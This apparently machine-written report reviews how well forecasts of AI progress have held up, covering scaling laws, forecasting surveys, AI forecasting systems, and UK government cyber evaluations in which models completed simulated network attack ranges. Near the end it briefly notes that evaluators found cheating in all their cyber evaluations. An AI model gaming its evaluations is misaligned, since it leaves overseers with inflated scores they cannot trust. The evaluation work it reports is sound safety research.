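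In the most detailed test, a second model that had seen the solution gave hints by influencing each token of the answer. With these hints, a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points. The actual score was 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

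That is a large improvement, but van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on models that already existed. It also requires worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. These would be harder to get for work such as running a company's network for a month.

Other researchers report good results when extrapolating less far. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in their small experiments. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on records of past training runs. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. It can also handle tasks on which scores level off or fall as models grow, which no single simple formula describes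 well.

### Predicting from models that already exist

Training a series of small models is expensive, and most researchers can't afford it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published models instead. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families and found that three underlying numbers explained about 97% of the variation. Roughly, these numbers represent general ability, reasoning and programming. The law then predicts success on a harder task from them:

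log-odds of success = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three ability scores, and the researchers estimate the β weights and α from models that have already attempted the task. Within a family, the ability scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Some families get more ability from the same compute than others, but the relationship between ability and performance on the harder task is the same for all of them, so researchers can fit one law to models from every family.

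To imitate a real forecast, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including multiplying two-digit numbers and unscrambling words. Success rates followed a smooth S-curve on all four, and models that did barely better than chance were often enough to predict where the curve would steepen. Such a curve can easily look like a jump in a study with only five models spread over a huge range of sizes. This supports the mirage side of the dispute, at least for these tasks.

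The law also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks of AI agents from the scores of clearly weaker models, without using GPT-4's training compute. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up on new models released by 1 September. The first reasoning models appeared just after that, so the check does not cover them.

Later work shows where a few general scores are not enough to predict a model's abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best benchmark scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. These limits have been mostly stable over time, but they keep rising in mathematical reasoning. A law fitted to older models would therefore underestimate new models in mathematics, where progress has been especially fast.

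*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested a formula for predicting agent performance on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. On a web-research benchmark, the formula's average error was about 6 points for teams of agents and 14 for single agents. It tended to overestimate how well single agents would do. All three models had the same score on a general index of ability, but they performed differently as single agents.

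### Gains from reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for loss describe pre-training, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a comparable law. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved as training went on, and found that it followed an S-curve:

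score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores closely followed the extended curve.

This forecast is much easier than OpenAI's for GPT-4 because it covers a doubling of compute within one run, whereas OpenAI predicted a new model with 10,000 times the compute. The curve may also have been fairly flat by then. For example, if the starting score is 30%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the score is 55% at 50,000 hours and 57% at 100,000. A forecaster who predicted no change would miss by only 2 points.

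Comparing training methods is more useful, because each method has its own ceiling and one that leads early can end up behind. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer can fit curves to the early part of several runs and continue only the most promising, but an outsider can't tell a method's ceiling from how much the company spends on reinforcement learning.

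### Gains from computation at answer time

Letting a model try a problem many times also makes its performance easier to predict. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, so a small model can show measurable progress on problems it almost always fails. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the resulting success rates with a formula much like the one for loss:

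−log(success within k attempts) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

E₀, C₀ and α differ for each number of attempts, k, so k affects how predictable the result is. Researchers can choose k with that in mind.

Developers can also predict what more computation will add to a model they have already trained. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on a research problem in parallel. Its developers fitted a law to results from Gemini 3.0 Pro, then adjusted it for Gemini 3.1 Pro using only runs with one or two agents. The adjusted law's predictions for eight agents were typically off by 3.6 percentile points. This method could save money on testing, but developers can't make the forecast until the new model exists.

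### What outsiders can't do

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data from the report that described its forecasts, citing competition and safety. Costa found that compute estimates are still missing for most closed models. Without them, outsiders can't fit a developer's scaling law or tell whether a surprisingly good model resulted from a better method or just more compute.

Knowing the total training compute wouldn't be enough either. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so doubling the reinforcement learning compute would have raised the total by less than 4%.

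Fully public tests use much smaller models. The largest Delphi model took 10²³ FLOP to train, slightly more than Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Delphi's results are therefore weak evidence about how well the same methods would work on a leading model in 2027.

Outsiders can still use observational laws, which need only benchmark scores. These laws can predict how a new model will do on a test nobody has run on it yet, but not what an untrained model will be able to do, because a model has no scores until someone has trained and tested it. To predict an untrained model's abilities, an outsider has to extrapolate ability scores over calendar time, which brings its own uncertainty.

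OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before starting large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same. If developers published such predictions, outsiders could check their accuracy without knowing how much compute went into the model.

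## How accurate have one-year forecasts of AI progress been?

Most scored forecasts of AI benchmark results have been too low, and the largest misses came on tests that models had barely begun to pass. Public predictions about human-level AI or mass job losses have mostly been too high. Both records are short, and the choice of questions and forecasters probably explains part of each pattern.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

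In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that his group had created. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of them. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected this score to rise to 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and that it rose to 50.3%.

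The forecasters also predicted 57% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, but the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, so their predictions were overconfident as well as too low. Scores rose somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat more slowly on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

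Minerva, the model that scored 50.3% on MATH, came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed one day earlier, the same forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains some of the overconfidence. But forecasters without that limit also did badly. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The score reached by June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

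Some forecasters did much better the following year. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the distribution he had published a year earlier. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did slightly better than Steinhardt, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

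Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgot that newer models would train on more data. He also failed to consider that the next record-holder might train on much less mathematical text than Minerva had. These mistakes pushed his forecast in opposite directions, so it was more accurate than his reasoning justified.

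The result also depended on the resolution rules, which excluded calculators and similar tools. Within weeks of the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH.

### Experts against superforecasters

The skill of superforecasters, generalists who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments, has not carried over well to AI. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, they could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

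The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By the time the organisers published their first scores, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on the AI questions:

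| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These forecasts looked two or three years ahead, so they were harder than one-year forecasts. The four outcomes also share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than either group expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Still, an event with a true probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, and bad luck doesn't easily explain the superforecasters' low probabilities on all four questions.

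Some superforecasters may not have kept up with AI news. In the first round of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had just reached 50%, and another model passed 55% within a year. Steinhardt suggests that many had failed to anticipate Minerva and may have run out of time to revise their forecasts. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round.

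Experts and superforecasters do not generally underestimate technological progress. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and both expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. But predicting no change would have worked very badly for the AI benchmarks.

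### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest's survey of 421 people is the most complete set of actual one-year forecasts. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and most questions concerned the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored much higher than earlier models on several of the survey's benchmarks.

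The respondents came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore far more optimistic about the speed of progress than most people, and probably more so than most AI researchers. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
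|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
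| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The last column measures calibration. Respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and between 111 and 149 of them gave a valid range for each question. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% target. Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result upwards, so that share may have changed. But all the respondents were forecasting the same five outcomes, so one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered the average considerably.

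The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups that were both wrong. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median among those who answered after it was about 10 points too high.

The early respondents underestimated progress, much as the MATH forecasters did in 2021. In both cases the best score was below 10% before one new model raised it by more than 20 points. Fitting S-curves shows that very low scores are little help in predicting when the steep part of the curve will begin.

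The median forecast for RE-Bench was also nearly exact, although the actual score comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks a newer model might have scored higher. Some respondents had predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven problems, probably because they hadn't checked whether their forecasts were possible.

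Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Why the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking contests invites scrutiny. Epoch AI considers these the two main reasons the forecasts were inaccurate.

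An outdated starting value in the survey probably contributed to the miss. The survey gave the best existing score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues say they were unaware of this when the survey was running. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would give 72%, so the outdated value could account for about half of the miss.

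The other half is harder to attribute to the survey, because even from 45%, reaching 82% meant a gain of 37 points in a year. The forecasters were also less sure than their median suggests. Of those who gave a valid range, 70% included 82% in it.

### OpenAI's risk ratings and AI revenue

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models:

| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
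|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | unresolved |

The median probabilities have a Brier score of 0.26 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop new threats, but a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did so.

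This grade is debatable. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it tracked the risk. Without that question, the Brier score would be 0.14, which is fairly good, so whether the forecasters look skilled depends on this one grading decision.

The forecasters underestimated revenue the most. Actual revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges included it. The starting value was again too low, because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024.

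The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applied to $6.4 billion, that gives about $22 billion, so a better starting value would have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8. Respondents who explained their forecasts often assumed that revenue would double or triple.

By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, but the share stayed well below 1%. Respondents may have expected other people to start worrying about AI because they were intensely interested in it themselves.

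### The forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems.

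The experts had apparently expected that result to take about five years. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a later set could be harder, so the score does not formally settle the question. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and several generations of stronger models have followed, so 14% looks much too low.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares a survey of the panel from April and May 2026 with one from about nine months earlier, and finds that both experts and superforecasters now expect AI to have a larger impact. A well-calibrated forecaster should be as likely to revise a forecast down as up, so one upward revision is weak evidence that the first forecasts were too low, and a series of them would be much stronger evidence.

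LEAP also shows that forecasts are easy to misunderstand. The institute corrected its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, because the report had misdescribed one of the questions. That question asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement, which is different from estimating the probability of the event itself.

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026. Nobody can give it a final score until the year ends, and December's best results may take some weeks to appear.

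### Lists of graded predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. It counts 33 of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right.

The predictions have no probabilities, so the success rate can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. It is also hard to say whether 48% is good, because that depends on how likely the predicted events were.

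The people who make the report's predictions also grade them, but the report publishes a reason for each grade and leaves the original wording of the predictions unchanged. Their latest grades, for the ten predictions made in 2025, were two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

The report did best on what companies would build and sell, scoring 75% with half credit, and 63% on research. It scored only 38% on both investment and geopolitics, though each had just four predictions. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for instance, the forecasters predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

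A yearly review of public statements about AI has found mostly overestimates. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025. Nine were overestimates, one was an underestimate, one was partly right, and one, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, was correct. One of the overestimates was that an AI agent would be able to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another was a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which a leading model had scored 37.2%.

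Twelve predictions is a small sample, and some of the grades are open to dispute. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this as false because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure, but someone who counted lines might grade it differently. Another predictor gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) in 2025. None did, but a single miss is weak evidence of how good a 60% forecast was.

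Taylor also collected predictions for 2026, and some can already be checked. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models could work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. If that means a 50% time horizon of eight hours, METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 makes him correct, although the confidence interval extended down to 5 hours. If it means doing a typical employee's work for a day without help, the evidence that he was right is much weaker. Emad Mostaque predicted that by 2026 AI could probably do any screen-based job better, faster and more cheaply than a person. That was far too optimistic, given that in October OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

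### Why the two kinds of record disagree

The benchmark forecasts and the public predictions mostly cover different things. Developers work directly on raising benchmark scores, but effects such as mass job losses also depend on how quickly companies adopt the technology.

Revenue is the one large exception to this explanation. It is a real-world effect, yet even the optimistic AI Digest respondents greatly underestimated it. Companies can evidently spend heavily on AI before it replaces many jobs.

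Selection also affects both records. Taylor points out that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. Someone who expects an uneventful year has little reason to announce it, and few people would repeat the announcement. The nine overestimates are therefore better evidence of which predictions attract attention than of what the average expert believed.

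The choice of benchmarks probably makes underestimates of progress more common. Designers build new tests from tasks that current models fail, so scores have a lot of room to rise. Forecasters also tend to be asked about benchmarks that developers care about. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, scores rose more slowly than expected on one benchmark, which measured resistance to misleading images. The largest surprise was on a mathematics benchmark, and developers went on to pursue mathematics intensively. A random sample of AI abilities might show fewer underestimates.

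The forecasters are also self-selected. Experts who agree to publish a numerical forecast may be more careful or better informed than those who offer an opinion casually. Steinhardt gives this as one reason the experts of 2022 did better than he had expected from his conversations with colleagues. A small prize for accuracy may also have encouraged them to try harder.

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. This would reduce the selection problem, because all the groups would answer the same questions and none could later drop the ones it forecast badly. Choosing which milestones to ask about would still be a problem.

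### How good AI systems have become at forecasting

In 2026 AI systems caught up with strong human forecasters on questions about politics, economics and other current events. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines questions from prediction platforms with questions that software generates from data such as share prices. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system has since outranked superforecasters on the platform questions too, where judgement about unusual events matters more.

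Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. It says the company has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led the AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly competition. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

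*The copier line* compares ForecastBench entries with the market prices that the forecasters were shown. Of 527 entries, 437 scored significantly worse than the market price, so copying the price would have given them a better score. This doesn't contradict parity between AI systems and superforecasters, since both could be worse than the market, but it makes parity less impressive.

Tournament results are also an imperfect test because human participants may not all try equally hard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. He now thinks AI systems are close to human performance, but a year earlier he wrote that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

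In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) published projections that AI systems would overtake its community of users in forecasting accuracy by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In May, *AI forecasting in 2026* described the systems as approaching the community's accuracy and said the professionals were still ahead. The first projection was therefore a little early, at least for the standard AI models that Metaculus tests with a common prompt. Specialised systems are about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

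Those specialised systems often use models from several developers to research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. The systems' makers can test them on past events by giving them only the information available beforehand, then change the instructions and try again. Human forecasters can't practise this way because they already know what happened.

AI systems are still weak at conditional questions, such as how many cyber attacks to expect if a developer releases a certain model. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's researchers think the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters.

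### Can AI systems forecast AI progress?

AI systems that forecast elections and share prices well may not be good at forecasting AI. The most direct test is CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, nearly a quarter of them in AI. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on these questions and scored them on advances that came after each model's training data ended.

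OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly chose which of four methods would lead to an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time when asked whether an advance would happen at all. None of the six models exceeded 53% on these yes-or-no questions, and answering "no" to every one would have scored 57%. The questions are hard because the false claims are slightly altered versions of real results. Questions about whether AI will pass a given benchmark score are usually much simpler.

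All six models also predicted dates that were too late. The median error was six and a half months for GPT-5.4 and more than two years for the older GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from the test's design, which included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would therefore tend to look too pessimistic on these questions.

That criticism does not apply to questions about future events. For one such question, Wu and colleagues told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the computer-use benchmark, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one example, but people have also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise.

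The researchers also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material. The date score is e^(−0.1 × months of error), so an exact answer scores 1.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will the advance happen? | 73% correct | 52.5% correct |
| Which method will lead to it? | 67% correct | 40% correct |
| When will it happen? | 0.65 | 0.54 |

A score of 0.65 corresponds to a steady error of about four months, and 0.54 to about six. People were clearly better on all three tasks, but they may have had an unfair advantage because they took part after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any events they recognised, but some could have remembered more than they realised.

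GPT-4o is also a very old model by the standards of late 2026, with training data that ended in October 2023. GPT-5.4 chose the right method far more often than GPT-4o across all the sciences, though it was no better at predicting whether an advance would happen. Neither model had the research tools and debate procedures that tournament-winning systems use. The CUSP comparison is therefore good evidence that people could beat an ordinary 2024 chatbot at forecasting AI research, but little evidence about whether they could beat this year's best forecasting systems.

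## How have forecasts of AI-enabled cyber attacks held up?

Forecasters have underestimated how well AI systems can hack, as they did with mathematics. Forecasts of how attackers would use AI look more accurate, but many are too vague to grade. Two British government bodies publish much of the relevant evidence. AISI tests models, and the NCSC writes threat assessments of what hostile actors can do and are likely to do.

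### How fast cyber abilities double

AISI measures hacking ability by time horizon, the length of cyber task a model can complete on its own, much as METR does for software work. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

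The horizon grows 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI's February estimate covers progress since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If that estimate is right, the horizon was already growing at the faster rate when the UK government publicised the eight-month figure in December 2025.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. In May, AISI could not say whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend. Its tests were little help because both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks.

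Models also improved quickly on AISI's expert-level tasks. In 2025 a model completed one for the first time. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The 2025 and 2026 tasks may differ, but the gain is too large for that to be the main explanation.

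The doubling times also depend on how much computation AISI allows. For the February estimate, each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising this kind of limit changes both the measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if testers miss it.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

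AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI's experts planted weaknesses in these networks for the model to find.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. It failed to finish another range, Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By mid-May it had finished Cooling Tower too.

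| Range | Model | Complete runs | 95% interval for success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May results | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May results | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May results | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

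(The intervals treat the attempts as independent and apply only to the conditions of each test.)

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both finish The Last Ones, which no model had done before April, but ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 or that GPT-5.5 had improved between tests.

AISI itself concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network. Its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It planned to build hardened ranges with real-time incident response.

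Zero Energy, which AISI reported on 1 December 2026, has the hardening but not the incident response. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solved it on its first attempt, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also solved it.

AISI's February trend would have given reason to doubt that prediction. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber horizon would more than double in the five months it took to build the range. Testers who want a range to last a year therefore have to design it for models far more capable than the ones they can try it on.

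GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to AISI's figures in Help Net Security. The time of about five hours reported in several headlines was for its fastest run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the median cost fell by 61% between two models released eleven weeks apart. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the per-task limit AISI used for its February trend.

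### What Zero Energy leaves open

AISI ran the test without safeguards or human defenders, and also made the network easier to attack in some ways. The computers ran automated protection, but AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users, and old equipment had not built up on it.

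The setup error matters most to forecasters because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. According to Mathur, AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but poor evidence that they can break in. AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

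The result also doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, since no one was looking for them. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's performance. A skilled attacker working with a model might do much better than the model alone, or only slightly better.

Some of these limits make the test easier than a real attack. Others probably make it harder, because many real companies have weaker protection than Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI now says it has no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. This statement is more confident than AISI's position in May, but nobody can score it because it gives no rate.

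### What the NCSC's probability words mean

The NCSC writes its forecasts in a fixed vocabulary, the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts share. Each term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
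| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The everyday meanings of the NCSC's probability terms can mislead. A "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance, and about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% probability gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. A single event that the NCSC called unlikely is therefore a weak test of its judgement.

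Most official warnings lack a probability yardstick like the one used in NCSC assessments. But using one doesn't make a vague prediction precise, and the NCSC uses its strongest term mainly for predictions that could hardly turn out wrong. The key judgements of its May 2025 assessment contain seven probability terms, and five of them are "almost certain". One of those five is attached to the obvious claim that weak security would give attackers more opportunities to misuse AI.

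### The January 2024 assessment

The main forecast in NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years.

The NCSC's annual reviews recorded 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, so serious attacks more than doubled during the forecast period. The forecast was probably right, but the counts don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

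The NCSC had written that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. Nationally significant incidents then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, while models improved enormously. The NCSC's test is too weak, because it would suggest that attackers had become worse at using AI that year, which is hard to believe.

The assessment also estimated the uplift for different kinds of attacker. Its scale runs from minimal through moderate uplift and "uplift" to significant uplift. Three of its five rows were:

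| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, commercial suppliers and organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people, including phishing | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and ways to exploit software flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Moving through a network after entry | Minimal | Minimal | None |

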